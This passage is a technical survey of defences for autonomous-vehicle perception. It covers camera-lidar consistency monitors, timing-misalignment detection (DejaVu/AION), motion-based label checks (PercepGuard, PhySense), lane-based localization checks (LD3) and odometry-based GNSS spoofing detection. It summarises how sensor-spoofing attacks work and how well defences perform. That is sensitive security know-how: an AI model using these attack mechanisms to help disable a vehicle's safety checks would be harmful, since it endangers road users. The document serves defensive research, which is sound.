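Stereo cameras address this weakness. With the example cameras, a vehicle at 20 metres has a disparity of 17.5 pixels, while a lidar distance of 30 metres corresponds to 11.7. The difference of nearly six pixels is well outside Zhang's tolerance of three. Pajic and Hallyburton recommended cameras with overlapping views for this reason, but Hallyburton added that no software had been "sufficiently validated" for deciding whether lidar and stereo data agree. Nor had anyone validated what a car should do when they disagree. Covering every direction would also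 take several pairs of cameras.

Zhang's work from the same period answers part of the first objection, but only for recorded data and large, nearby falsifications. It proposes ignoring a sensor that the comparisons have identified as giving false data, but otherwise leaves the choice of fallback largely open.

### Why fusion can hide the disagreement

Fusion usually gives more weight to the more precise sensor. In a standard formula for combining two distances, each one's weight is $1/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is its typical error. Suppose the lidar's error is 5 centimetres and a single camera's is 2 metres. If the lidar gives 30 metres and the camera gives 20, the fused distance is

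$$\frac{30/0.05^2 + 20/2^2}{1/0.05^2 + 1/2^2} \approx 29.99 \text{ metres}.$$

The camera shifts the fused result by less than a centimetre, so the result does not reveal that the two sensors disagree by five times the expected error of about 2 metres. Weighting lidar this heavily is sensible when both sensors' readings are genuine, but it also makes a false lidar reading very influential. Neural networks that fuse sensors do not apply this formula explicitly, but many depend on lidar in a similar way.

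*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes tests on a complete military-style autonomous vehicle with malicious software inside its lidar. Although the cameras worked normally, false lidar data alone could stop the vehicle or make it swerve around obstacles that did not exist. According to the paper, this is consistent with software that relies heavily on lidar to determine the shape of obstacles.

In *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues at Duke assumed that an attacker had compromised one sensor from within but had no access to the vehicle's other computers. Falsifying only the camera data had little effect on safety because the fused result depended heavily on lidar, whereas falsifying only the lidar data could lead to emergency braking or a collision.

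They proposed two defences. The first is a monitor that estimates the probability that the sensors disagree. It reduced the success rate of attacks that add false objects to below 20 per cent. In the second, the software builds separate tracks, which are records of an object's position over time, from each sensor's detections and then combines them. An error in the lidar data therefore cannot influence the camera's tracks before they are combined. With this defence, fewer than 5 per cent of attacks of any kind led to a safety-critical incident.

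Both defences depend on one sensor being uncompromised. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) simulated false camera and lidar data that supported each other. The later section on coordinated attacks covers this case.

### A check before fusion on a real car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, April 2026) describes a monitor that compares camera and lidar data before they reach the fusion software. One neural network lists the objects in the camera image and another lists those in the lidar scan. The monitor checks whether the objects' class, distance and size match, within tolerances set by a hazard analysis. Aslam, Habib and colleagues installed it on a Volkswagen ID.3.

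The monitor checks only a zone around the car that grows with its speed and braking distance and bends with its steering angle. The sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so comparing every object would cause frequent alarms over distant or harmless differences. A disagreement outside the zone produces no alarm until the object enters it, so the zone has to be large enough to leave time for the fallback.

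For the test, the researchers attached a picture of a car to a box and put it on the road in a car park. The camera network classified it as a truck. The lidar network found only a few points and did not assign them to any vehicle class. When the box entered the zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and triggered an emergency stop.

The stop was reasonable because a box was in the way, but the full design responds less drastically to some disagreements. It takes a majority vote among several perception networks and excludes the one that differs. The test used only two networks, so a disagreement left no majority. The design also includes a simpler backup that groups lidar points and fits basic shapes to them without a neural network, but Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated the automatic switch to it.

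The evaluation was qualitative, with no detection or false-alarm rates, and covered ordinary perception errors rather than attacks. It does show that such a comparison can run on a moving car and bring the car to a stop. The project's next step is to take measurements on public roads, which should show how often real objects trigger the same alarm.

### Genuine frames at the wrong time

Every method so far assumes that the camera image and the lidar scan come from the same moment. In a car with automotive Ethernet, a timing protocol synchronises the sensors' clocks with a master clock, and every frame has a timestamp. The fusion software pairs frames by timestamp. A common ROS 2 tool, for example, accepts pairs whose timestamps differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

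Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving*, studied what happens when this timing is false. Their attack, DejaVu, requires access to the vehicle's internal network and makes old frames seem current without changing their content. The frames are real recordings of real objects, so they contain nothing unusual for tests of lidar shadows or image content to detect.

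The effect of a delay depended on the task and the sensor. For object detection, a lidar delay of one frame reduced average precision for cars by 88.5 per cent in the fusion program MVXNet and by 65.6 per cent in another, BEVFusion. Delaying the camera made almost no difference to MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's score for cars by about 7 per cent. The camera mattered more for tracking, where the program MMF-JDT lost 73 per cent of its accuracy when the camera was three frames late.

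These figures probably overstate the danger of a very short delay. Average precision counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by enough, which is 70 per cent in KITTI's standard test for cars. A box 4 metres long that lags by 1 metre overlaps the true one by only 60 per cent, so it counts as a miss even though the software has found the car. Zhang also found, in separate experiments on camera-based detectors, that an attack's effect on precision did not determine its effect on driving safety.

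Late data can still cause a crash. In a simulation with Autoware, delayed lidar scans made the estimated position drift until the car hit the kerb.

Some timing faults are easy to detect. The 2023 Duke study by Hallyburton and colleagues describes a check on the intervals between lidar packets. If $y$ is the difference between the expected and measured interval, and $\sigma$ is its normal spread, the packet passes when

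$$\left(\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)^2 \le \gamma.$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 9 would flag about 0.27 per cent of genuine intervals if the noise follows a normal distribution. One lidar in the study sends about 175 packets per scan, so at ten scans a second the check would raise nearly five false alarms every second. It therefore needs a much higher threshold. The check also tests only the packets' reported send times, not the age of the scene they contain.

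The defence that Shahriar and colleagues proposed, AION, examines the content of the frames. A neural network converts each camera frame and each lidar frame into a list of 256 numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when the frames come from the same moment and dissimilar when they don't. If $r_C^{(i)}$ is the list for camera frame $i$ and $r_L^{(j)}$ the list for lidar frame $j$, their similarity is

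$$S_{ij} = \frac{r_C^{(i)} \cdot r_L^{(j)}}{\|r_C^{(i)}\|\,\|r_L^{(j)}\|},$$

which is close to 1 for a matching pair. AION keeps the latest five frames from each sensor and arranges their similarities in a five-by-five table. With correct timing, the highest values lie on the diagonal, where each camera frame meets the lidar frame of the same moment. A method called dynamic time warping searches for the path through the table with the highest total similarity, $\phi$. The anomaly score is $a = 5 - \phi$. Five pairs with a similarity of 0.95 would give a score of 0.25, and five with a similarity of 0.6 would give a score of 2.

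Shahriar and colleagues measured accuracy with the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen misaligned sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AION scored 0.94 to 0.97 on nuScenes and 0.92 to 0.98 on KITTI.

Such scores can still leave many false alarms. If the anomaly scores for genuine and misaligned sequences followed normal distributions with equal spread, an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 would mean that detecting 95 per cent of misaligned sequences also flagged about 15 per cent of genuine ones. A car checking ten times a second would then average more than one false alarm a second. Requiring the alarm to persist would remove some of these but would delay detection further.

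How much extra computing AION needs depends on what the car already runs. For nuScenes, AION reused BEVFusion's existing image and lidar processing and added only a small network. For KITTI, it first processed the raw data with two separate networks. The researchers trained a separate version for each data set and ran their experiments on a server with three workstation graphics cards, so the experiments are a poor guide to how fast AION would run on a car's own computer.

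AION cannot reliably detect a delay that affects both sensors equally, because the old image and the old scan still match. A stationary car in a still scene produces a similar pattern without an attack. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding inertial measurements or CAN bus messages, which could show that the car has moved while the recorded scene has not changed.

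## Checking whether a detected object moves like its label

A camera and a lidar can agree on where an object is even when the software has mislabelled it. If a pattern on the back of a car makes the detector label the car as a person, the distance and outline may still be right, so comparing the two sensors would not reveal the error. The planner uses the label to predict what the object will do, so a vehicle that mistakes a car in its lane for a pedestrian may brake hard in fast motorway traffic.

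In perception software, a detector labels each object, and a tracker links the object's boxes from successive frames into a track. Most systems produce the label and the track separately, so a semantic consistency check can test whether the two agree.

In the image from the earlier example camera, a person 1.7 metres tall and 20 metres ahead is about 60 pixels tall. If the car carrying the camera drives at 54 km/h and the person stands still, the distance shrinks to 5 metres in one second and the person's bounding box grows to 238 pixels tall. If an object labelled "person" has a box that stays 60 pixels tall, it must also be travelling at 54 km/h, which suggests it is a car.

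### PercepGuard

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, turned this idea into a detector called PercepGuard. For each frame $i$ it takes four numbers from the tracker: the box's horizontal and vertical position, its height and its width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, combines these numbers $b_i$ with its memory of the earlier frames:

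$$g_i = R(b_i, g_{i-1}).$$

A final layer converts the memory $g_i$ into a probability for each class, such as car or pedestrian. If the most probable class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It never examines the pixels, so the check doesn't depend on how an attacker falsified the image. The researchers assumed the attacker could alter an object's appearance or disturb the sensors from outside, but had no access to the vehicle's internal network.

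Accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which Man and colleagues equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their recordings had five frames a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds. An object moves a sixth as far between frames at 30 frames a second, so the tests don't show that five frames would be enough at that rate.

PercepGuard raised false alarms on 5 per cent of genuine tracks in BDD100K, a collection of driving videos from the United States, and on 8 per cent in videos from the CARLA simulator. At the 5 per cent rate, a car that met 20 new objects a minute would average one false alarm a minute.

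In the main tests, the attacks changed a car's label to "person". PercepGuard detected at least 99.6 per cent of these falsifications when the attacker did not know about the defence. When attackers knew exactly how it worked, the detection rate fell to 85.7 per cent in the hardest of the tests that confined the pattern to the car, and to 42 per cent when the falsification could cover more than half of the image.

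### What the vehicle's own speed adds

A track in the image shows only relative motion. A bounding box that keeps its size could belong to a car moving at the same speed as the camera, or to a pedestrian standing in front of a stationary camera. The speed of the vehicle carrying the camera distinguishes the two cases. Man and colleagues therefore added that vehicle's velocity and the object's relative velocity to the network's inputs. Each velocity has three components, so the input grew from four numbers per frame to ten.

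They then tested this version in simulation against attackers who knew the defence and could falsify different sensors:

| Falsified sensors | Falsifications detected |
|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and vehicle speed sensor | 85.3% |
| All three | 72.7% |

Falsifying the relative velocity from lidar made little difference, because the network can partly infer it from how fast the box grows. The network cannot infer the vehicle's own speed from the track in this way.

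Detection was 86 per cent on real recordings without the added speeds and 99 per cent in simulation with them. Man and colleagues credit the speeds with the increase, but some of it may come from the change of data, and the paper reports no comparable simulated test without the speeds. False alarms stayed at about 8 per cent.

The researchers also made 45 videos in a car park and on a campus street, using a screen or a projector to falsify the appearance of the vehicle ahead. People drove both vehicles, and PercepGuard analysed the recordings afterwards. It detected 43 of the 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph (3 km/h), a normal speed for a pedestrian.

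### Later tests of PercepGuard

Other teams obtained weaker results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) tested PercepGuard on 147 sequences in which cars were mislabelled as pedestrians. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.781 out of 1. In *PhySense* (2024), Yu, Li and colleagues found that PercepGuard detected 95.9 per cent of attacks but raised false alarms on 23.3 per cent of genuine objects. It often misclassified real pedestrians and cyclists as vehicles. They attributed this partly to gaps in the tracks of attacked objects, which made cyclists appear to jump forward at the speed of a car.

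A check on labels is also of little use when the label is right. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes false lidar data that slightly shifted objects' boxes, and PercepGuard detected it in only 4 of 400 scenes. Like the lidar checks CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, PercepGuard cannot test an object that the detector has missed. Several of PercepGuard's designers addressed attacks on tracking in another system, which Muller, Man and colleagues describe in *VOGUES* (2024). That system reconstructs the parts of each object and matches them with the outputs of the detector and tracker.

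More recent work has exposed a deeper weakness in PercepGuard, which takes both the label and the track from the same camera, so a false image can alter both. In tests on drones that follow a target by camera, *FlyTrap* (2025) reports that an attack got past PercepGuard at every alarm threshold tried. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, adapted the idea to protect ports from disguised boats and took the motion from radar, which a false camera image cannot alter. For driving systems in which one learned model does everything, *AD$^2$* (2026) proposes checking for consistency between overlapping cameras and between successive frames.

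### The cues in PhySense

PhySense, the system that Yu and colleagues built, tests a label against more than motion. It first uses a neural network to estimate a three-dimensional box for each object from the camera image. It then calculates speed and acceleration from the box's centre $c$ in successive frames. With $r$ frames a second, the acceleration along one axis is

$$a(t) = r^2\left[c(t) - 2c(t - 1/r) + c(t - 2/r)\right].$$

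This calculation magnifies small errors. At ten frames a second, an error of 10 centimetres in the latest position changes the calculated acceleration by 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can reach by braking. PhySense therefore ignores vertical motion, which is usually too small to distinguish from noise, and does not rely on any single cue.

It combines four. To measure the value of each, Yu and colleagues removed it and retrained the system:

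| Cue | How PhySense assesses it | Labels corrected without it |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Compares the box's dimensions with those of known objects | 70.2% |
| Texture | Analyses patterns of light and dark in eight small regions | 87.0% |
| Behaviour | Recognises actions such as a left turn from the object's track | 83.3% |
| Interaction | Applies rules to pairs of objects, such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist | 88.6% |

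With all four cues, PhySense corrected 98.3 per cent. Size contributed most, so PhySense depends less on motion than PercepGuard does.

For size, it uses Bayes' rule. If $s$ is a narrow range of lengths and $y$ a class, then

$$P(y \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(s)}.$$

Suppose a data set has eight cars for every truck, and 30 per cent of the cars but only 10 per cent of the trucks fall in a certain range. An object in that range is a car with probability $2.4/2.5$, or 96 per cent. Classifying objects by this probability works well on average but makes a small truck look like a car.

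Interactions between road users help reveal wrong labels because a mislabelled object still affects the traffic around it. If a car follows a "person" at a steady distance and matches its speed, the "person" is probably a vehicle.

### Detecting and correcting the label

PhySense combines the cues in a conditional random field, a graph with one node for each object and a line between objects that interact. In simplified form, it gives every possible set of labels $y$ a score:

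$$E = \sum_k \left[A_k(y_k) + w_1(y_k)\,B_k(y_k) + \sum_{j} w_2(y_k, y_j)\right].$$

Here $A_k$ measures how well the size and texture of object $k$ fit its label, and $B_k$ measures how well its behaviour fits. The last sum covers the objects $j$ that interact with object $k$. Training sets the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, because some cues are more informative for some classes. PhySense chooses the labels with the highest total score. If its label for an object differs from the detector's, it reports an attack and outputs its own label as the correction.

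Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on clips of single objects: 21,763 from nuScenes, 5,212 from KITTI and 26,854 from CARLA. It detected over 99 per cent of the false labels in each set and corrected at least 98 per cent. Its false alarm rate was zero on KITTI and about 5 per cent on the other two. The paper also gives a miss rate of about 5 per cent for nuScenes, which is hard to reconcile with a detection rate above 99 per cent.

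The clips included only objects that the detector had labelled correctly before the attack, so the tests left out the detector's ordinary mistakes. PhySense made most of its errors by confusing cars with trucks. Yu and colleagues consider this a minor problem because an automated vehicle would usually respond to both in the same way.

The researchers also tested PhySense on 8.6 hours of driving recorded with the cameras of a Tesla Model 3, including drives behind vehicles with falsified appearances. They analysed the recordings with their own detector, so this did not test Tesla's software. PhySense performed slightly worse than on the data sets because passing people and vehicles sometimes hid the target.

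When attackers knew the defence, 12 per cent of the falsifications produced by their most successful approach got past PhySense in at least one clip. Yu and colleagues don't report the share of clips affected, so this figure can't be compared with PercepGuard's detection rates.

Here too, a later test gave a lower figure. In *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), PhySense corrected 86.5 per cent of false labels on nuScenes, against 92.1 per cent for a new method. The new method estimates one set of class probabilities from appearance, $P$, and another from motion, $Q$, and measures their disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

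$$D = \sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} + \sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

If an object's appearance gives a 90 per cent probability that it is a person and its motion gives 80 per cent, with a car as the only alternative, the divergence $D$ between the two estimates is about 0.08. If the probabilities are 70 and 30 per cent, $D$ is about 0.68. When $D$ exceeds 0.2, the system uses the label from motion. Against attackers who knew the method, it corrected only 72.4 per cent of the false labels.

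### Finishing before the next frames arrive

PhySense's first implementation performed its calculations one after another. Yu and colleagues timed each stage:

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Size | 5.8 ms |
| Texture | 36.5 ms |
| Behaviour | 1.8 ms |
| Interaction | 0.1 ms |
| Building the graph | 11.8 ms |
| Choosing the labels | 14.2 ms |

These times add up to about 70 milliseconds. Analysing texture takes more than half of that because the program examines eight regions on every object. The researchers reduced the delay by running independent tasks in parallel on several processor cores. The number of objects changes little between frames, so the program uses the previous frame's count to decide how many tasks to run at once.

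They also used pipelining, so an earlier stage can process the second frame while a later stage chooses labels for the first. If three stages take 23 milliseconds each, the system produces a result every 23 milliseconds, although each frame still takes 69 milliseconds. Pipelining lets the system keep up with the camera, and parallel work shortens the wait for each frame.

PhySense also reduces computation by reusing labels that matched the detector's in earlier frames, so the graph is used mainly for new and disputed objects. After these changes, the average running time was 37 milliseconds, about 47 per cent less than the original stages took in total. In a simulated drive, adding PhySense changed the car's path by less than 3 centimetres on average along each axis.

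### Genuine objects that move strangely

A correctly labelled object can still move unusually for its label. A person on an electric scooter has the outline of a pedestrian but may travel at 25 km/h, and someone sitting in the open back of a lorry moves at the lorry's speed. American school buses carry stop signs on folding arms, so a moving stop sign, which Man and colleagues give as an example of an inconsistency, can also be genuine.

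A car on a trailer would probably pass PercepGuard, because it moves along the road at an ordinary speed for a car. PhySense might be more likely to flag it, since the car appears to follow the towing vehicle at an impossibly short distance. Neither paper reports a test with scooters or trailers. PercepGuard's tests on real recordings covered only bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks, and PhySense used the same five classes.

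Man and colleagues answer that a security check needs only broad groups. If pedestrians and cyclists form one group and motor vehicles another, a scooter rider who moves like a cyclist raises no alarm. However, the check can then no longer detect a false label if the true label belongs to the same group. They also suggest more training data and separate networks for motorways and residential streets, and warn against using a network in Britain that was trained on American roads without adjusting it first. When they trained PercepGuard on simulated driving and tested it on real recordings, its false-alarm rate rose to 17 per cent.

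An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some kinds of traffic. Reifschneider's check on boats raised false alarms for 4.9 per cent of genuine traffic overall but 12.3 per cent of recreational craft. On roads, the 2026 successor to PhySense had the most difficulty separating genuine from falsified bicycles and pedestrians, which naturally move more erratically than buses and trucks.

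When a genuine vehicle braked sharply, the successor's disagreement score briefly reached or crossed the alarm threshold and then fell, whereas under attack it stayed high. Raising an alarm only if the disagreement lasts would prevent the brief alarm during braking, but it would not help with the scooter rider, who keeps moving like a cyclist.

For such cases, Man and colleagues recommend reporting the anomaly to the planner instead of having it ignore the object. Correcting the label automatically is riskier because it could relabel a real person as a vehicle. A planner that receives both labels can leave the space a pedestrian needs while allowing for the speed of a vehicle.

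## Checking position against lane markings and odometry

A vehicle can label every object around it correctly and still leave the road if its position estimate is wrong. If the software places a car that is centred in its lane half a metre too far left, the controller steers it half a metre to the right of the lane's centre. A position check needs a reference that the false data has not affected, such as lane markings or the car's own measured motion.

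### How a filter can follow a false position

Highly automated vehicles usually combine satellite positioning, lidar map matching and inertial sensors, which fail in different ways. Satellite positioning works almost anywhere outdoors, but reflections from buildings can cause large errors. Lidar map matching is usually accurate to centimetres, though bad weather or an outdated map makes it less accurate. Inertial sensors let the software update the position estimate between readings from the other two, but their errors accumulate.

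A Kalman filter is the standard way to combine them. It predicts the new position from the previous one and the inertial measurements, then corrects the prediction with each satellite or lidar position. In one dimension, the correction is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R},$$

where $x_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted position, $z$ is the measured one, and $P$ and $R$ are the variances of their errors. The less certain the prediction, the further a measurement moves the estimate.

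Suppose lidar matching has been working well, so the prediction has a typical error of 5 centimetres, while the satellite position's typical error is 50 centimetres. Then $K$ is about 0.01, and a satellite position that is false by 1 metre moves the estimate by 1 centimetre. If the lidar map is out of date and the prediction's typical error grows to 50 centimetres, $K$ is 0.5, and the same false position moves the estimate by half a metre. The next prediction starts from this shifted estimate, so a correct lidar position may then look wrong.

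Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found in *Drift with Devil* that at such unpredictable moments, satellite spoofing alone could take over the fused position in a production-grade system and send the car off the road or into the wrong lane. *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examined how the vehicle's own motion affects this weakness. Authenticating satellite signals would help, and Europe's Galileo system now offers authentication. But most automated vehicles on the road have older receivers that cannot use it, according to Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues (2026) in *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*.

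### LD3's comparison with the lane

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents LD3, a defence based on lane detection, which finds the painted lines in a camera image. Driver-assistance systems use lane detection to keep a car centred. Highly automated vehicles generally do not use it for localization, because it locates the car within its lane but not on the map.

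Lane detection is a fairly independent reference for checking position, provided that lidar matching does not already rely on the markings. To test whether it does, researchers erased the markings from recorded lidar scans or moved them sideways by half a lane. The typical position error of Apollo's lidar matching stayed between 6.3 and 6.5 centimetres, and Autoware's did not change.

LD3 makes its comparison about 20 times a second. It looks up the latest fused position in the car's map, which stores the course and width of every lane, and calculates the car's offset from the centreline, $D_{\text{pos}}$. Offsets to the left are positive. It then calculates the same offset from the camera image. If the map gives a lane width $w$, and the camera places the left line at a distance $d_{\text{left}}$ or the right line at $d_{\text{right}}$, the offset is

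$$D_{\text{lane}} = \frac{w}{2} - d_{\text{left}} \quad\text{or}\quad D_{\text{lane}} = d_{\text{right}} - \frac{w}{2}.$$

If a lane is 3.5 metres wide and the left line is 1.45 metres away, the car is 0.3 metres left of centre. LD3 uses whichever line is nearer. This helps where a lane splits, because lane detection often misses one line there or picks the wrong one, which is usually further away.

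The residual is $r = D_{\text{pos}} - D_{\text{lane}}$. Both offsets include the car's real displacement, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors in the two estimates. LD3 adds up the amounts by which successive residuals exceed 0.6 metres and raises an alarm when the sum passes 0.1 metres, so a single residual above 0.7 metres is enough. The next section explains this method. LD3 tests the fused position because raw satellite positions are noisy and would cause more false alarms.

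### Stopping without a trusted position

The fallback has to work without a driver. Pulling over to the roadside would require a reliable position, which the car no longer has, so LD3 stops it in its current lane. The planned path follows the centreline and the car brakes at 4 m/s². From 98 km/h, the average speed when the alarm was raised in the highway tests, stopping takes about 7 seconds and 93 metres.

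The car still has to steer over that distance. Relying on lane detection alone would be risky because an attacker may have falsified the camera's view instead. LD3 therefore combines both offsets in a second Kalman filter and treats the source with the larger recent offsets as less certain:

$$R_{\text{pos}} = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sum |D_{\text{pos}}|}{\sum |D_{\text{lane}}|}} + (1-\lambda)P_{\text{pos}}, \qquad R_{\text{lane}} = \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\sum |D_{\text{lane}}|}{\sum |D_{\text{pos}}|}} + (1-\lambda)P_{\text{lane}}.$$

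The sums cover a short recent period, $P$ is each source's self-reported uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the position offsets add up to four times the lane offsets, $R_{\text{pos}}$ is 2 and $R_{\text{lane}}$ is 0.5, so lane detection gets about four times as much weight.

How the car responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. Shen and colleagues also tried a simpler response, braking while still steering by the fused position. On one highway recording, more than 75 per cent of the attacks still pushed the car far enough to leave the road, even though the alarm was correct every time. None of the attacks did so when the car used LD3's full response.

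### What the perfect score covers

On recorded sensor data, LD3 detected 100 per cent of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0 per cent. The 562 attack cases came from only four drives in the KAIST urban data set from South Korea, with 344 from two drives on local roads and 218 from two on highways. The cases differ mainly in when the attack began, so they are far from 562 independent trials. The researchers added the false offsets to the recordings and left out stretches without lane markings, such as intersections.

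LD3's alarm settings were also chosen on the same four drives. LD3 ignores differences of up to 0.6 metres between the two offsets, and the offsets never differed by that much during normal driving, so the absence of false alarms follows from the choice of setting. False alarms could still occur on a new road. On one of the highway drives, the error in lane detection averaged 0.29 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If these errors were normally distributed, the error would exceed 0.7 metres by chance in about one check in 50,000, or once every 40 minutes. This is only a rough figure because errors in successive images are related, but each such alarm would stop a car on a highway.

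The recorded tests probably also make the alarm look earlier than it would be on a real car. On average, it came when the false offset was still below 0.5 metres, although LD3 ignores residuals of up to 0.6 metres. This is likely because the researchers modelled the attack by leaving the false offset in the fused position and shifting the lane offset by the same amount in the opposite direction, which makes the residual about twice the error. In one example the alarm came at 0.36 metres, when the residual would have been just over 0.7 metres. In a moving car, the residual would equal the error. LD3 would still detect attacks that must reach 1.3 metres on local roads or 1.9 metres on highways to succeed, but with less time to spare, since the wheels reach the lane line at about 0.7 metres.

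Another test used a 25-kilometre drive recorded at around 11 pm. The recording had no lidar data, so the researchers applied false offsets from an earlier experiment directly to the position. LD3 detected the attack in all 98 attacked segments and raised no false alarms in the 98 unaltered ones.

### Closed-loop tests in Apollo and Autoware

In a closed-loop test, the car's reaction to the false position changes the data that the check receives next. Shen and colleagues added LD3 to Apollo 5.0 and drove it in the LGSVL simulator. They ran each of four scenarios ten times with each response, starting the attack at different moments. The table gives the average maximum offset from the lane centre, in metres.

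| Scenario and top speed | Offset at which the wheels reach the line | LD3 | Braking, but steering by the fused position | No defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight single lane, 72 km/h | 0.83 | 0.47 | 1.69 | 7.94 |
| Straight single lane, 97 km/h | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 7.93 |
| Straight city road, 64 km/h | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 1.84 |
| Curved city road, 60 km/h | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

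Under attack, the car always stopped in its lane with LD3. With no defence, it fell off the single-lane road and hit obstacles in the city. The car with LD3 also completed all 40 attack-free runs without a false alarm. The simulator had no lidar map, so Apollo took its position directly from the simulator, with one recorded sequence of false offsets added. The runs therefore tested the alarm and the stop but not the fusion filter.

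The second implementation ran in Autoware on a test vehicle the size of a small car, in a marked lane in a car park. With LD3, the vehicle's maximum deviation over three runs averaged 0.27 metres at 7 km/h and 0.36 metres at 14 km/h, and it always stopped within 10 centimetres of the centre. Without LD3, it strayed more than 2 metres before the researchers stopped it by remote control. Autoware's lane detector gave line positions only in pixels, so the researchers calculated the lane offset from the map and the vehicle's true position. The test therefore did not measure how the camera would have performed.

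### What lane markings cannot reveal

LD3 switches itself off where the map has no lane markings. To estimate how much protection is lost, Shen and colleagues used 1,813 attack cases, of which only 15 (0.8 per cent) took the car off course in such places. The figure depends on their finding that an attacker cannot choose when the fusion filter becomes vulnerable. It also depends on the roads they recorded, and LD3 would protect less of a journey in a town with many intersections or worn paint. Snow is a smaller problem than one might expect, since 170 of the 562 cases came from a drive with snow on the road.

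Lane markings also give almost no information about position along the road. A car whose position estimate is 20 metres behind its true position may brake late for a junction, even though its estimated offset from the centreline is correct.

A small sideways error in the fused position can persist without an alarm. With perfect lane detection, the error could reach 0.7 metres, enough to bring the wheels to the line. If lane detection erred in the same direction, the undetected error could reach 1.29 metres in the worst case the researchers calculated. They consider that case unrealistic because the attacker would need precise control of the fused position and exact knowledge of where lane detection fails.

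When only the lane detection is false, LD3 raises an alarm and the car stops. In simulated stops based on recorded attacks on lane detection, the car strayed by an average of 8 centimetres, because it steers by the fused position until the alarm, after which the filter gives the false lane data little weight. But the stop is unnecessary, and on a fast road it can be dangerous. LaneGuard, a defence designed by Sato, Wang and colleagues, reverses the comparison by checking the detected road shape against a coarse position and public maps.

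### Odometry as a reference

Odometry can test movement along the road as well as across it. The natural comparison is between two displacements over the same interval:

$$r_t = \Delta p_{\text{sat}} - \Delta p_{\text{odo}},$$

where $\Delta p_{\text{sat}}$ comes from two successive satellite positions and $\Delta p_{\text{odo}}$ from the car's own sensors. The defence ISD-SLAM, described earlier, makes a similar comparison for lidar positions.

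A slow drift in position is harder to detect this way than a sudden jump. If a false position drifts forward by 10 centimetres a second, the discrepancy grows by only 1 centimetre every tenth of a second, well within ordinary noise, but reaches a metre after ten seconds. But odometry errors also add up. If worn tyres make the wheels 1 per cent smaller than the software assumes, a car at 72 km/h accumulates an error of 20 centimetres a second, twice as fast as the drift.

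Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, trained a neural network for this problem. Its inputs include the current displacement residual, how the residual is changing and how much excess has accumulated. They trained it on part of one data set and tested it on the rest and on two others:

| Test data | Attacks detected | Average detection delay | False-alarm rate |
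|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the first data set | 100% | 3.5 s | 0.3% |
| Second data set | 75% | 19 s | 1.3% |
| Third data set, one continuous sequence | 100% (both attacks) | 35 s | 12.7% |

A car at 50 km/h travels almost half a kilometre in 35 seconds. On the third data set, a simpler detector that uses a Kalman filter also found both attacks, with an average delay of 25.5 seconds and no false alarms, so the network's extra complexity brought no clear gain there. Without accumulation as an input, the network detected only half the attacks in the first data set, after an average of 166 seconds. The method assumes that nobody has falsified the motion sensors.

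Aldeen and colleagues compare manoeuvres instead of small distances. A vision-language model, which processes images together with text, receives camera frames and the changes in speed, acceleration and rotation over four seconds. It classifies the car as turning left, turning right, going straight or standing still, and the system compares the result with the satellite track.

In tests on recorded drives in Alabama with falsified positions added, the system detected every false turn and every case in which a stationary car seemed to be moving. When the reported position froze while the car kept moving, it was right in 88 to 93 per cent of cases. The method can therefore detect a position that would lead a car down the wrong street. It is not designed to detect slow drift that leaves the manoeuvre unchanged, or false camera images.

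### Predicting where image points should appear

Visual odometry estimates motion from how fixed points, such as the corners of buildings, shift between camera images. In *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (ICRA 2025), Xu, Deng and Zhang use this to check a robot's estimate of its own motion.

Their detector finds distinctive points in successive images and works out their positions in three dimensions. If $M_t$ is a point's position relative to the camera, and the robot's odometry gives a rotation $R$ and a shift $r$ for the next step, the point should move to

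$$M_{t+1} = R M_t + r.$$

The detector projects this position into the new image, finds the nearest matching point there and measures the distance between the two. It then adjusts the estimated position and direction of the camera to minimise the average mismatch. If a large mismatch remains, the odometry does not fit the images.

For a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a point 20 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right lies 70 pixels from the image centre. After the car moves forward 1 metre, the point should be 73.7 pixels from the centre. If the odometry reports 2 metres instead, the detector predicts 77.8 pixels, a mismatch of about 4 pixels. Errors in rotation are more obvious, since a false turn of one degree shifts points near the centre by about 12 pixels.

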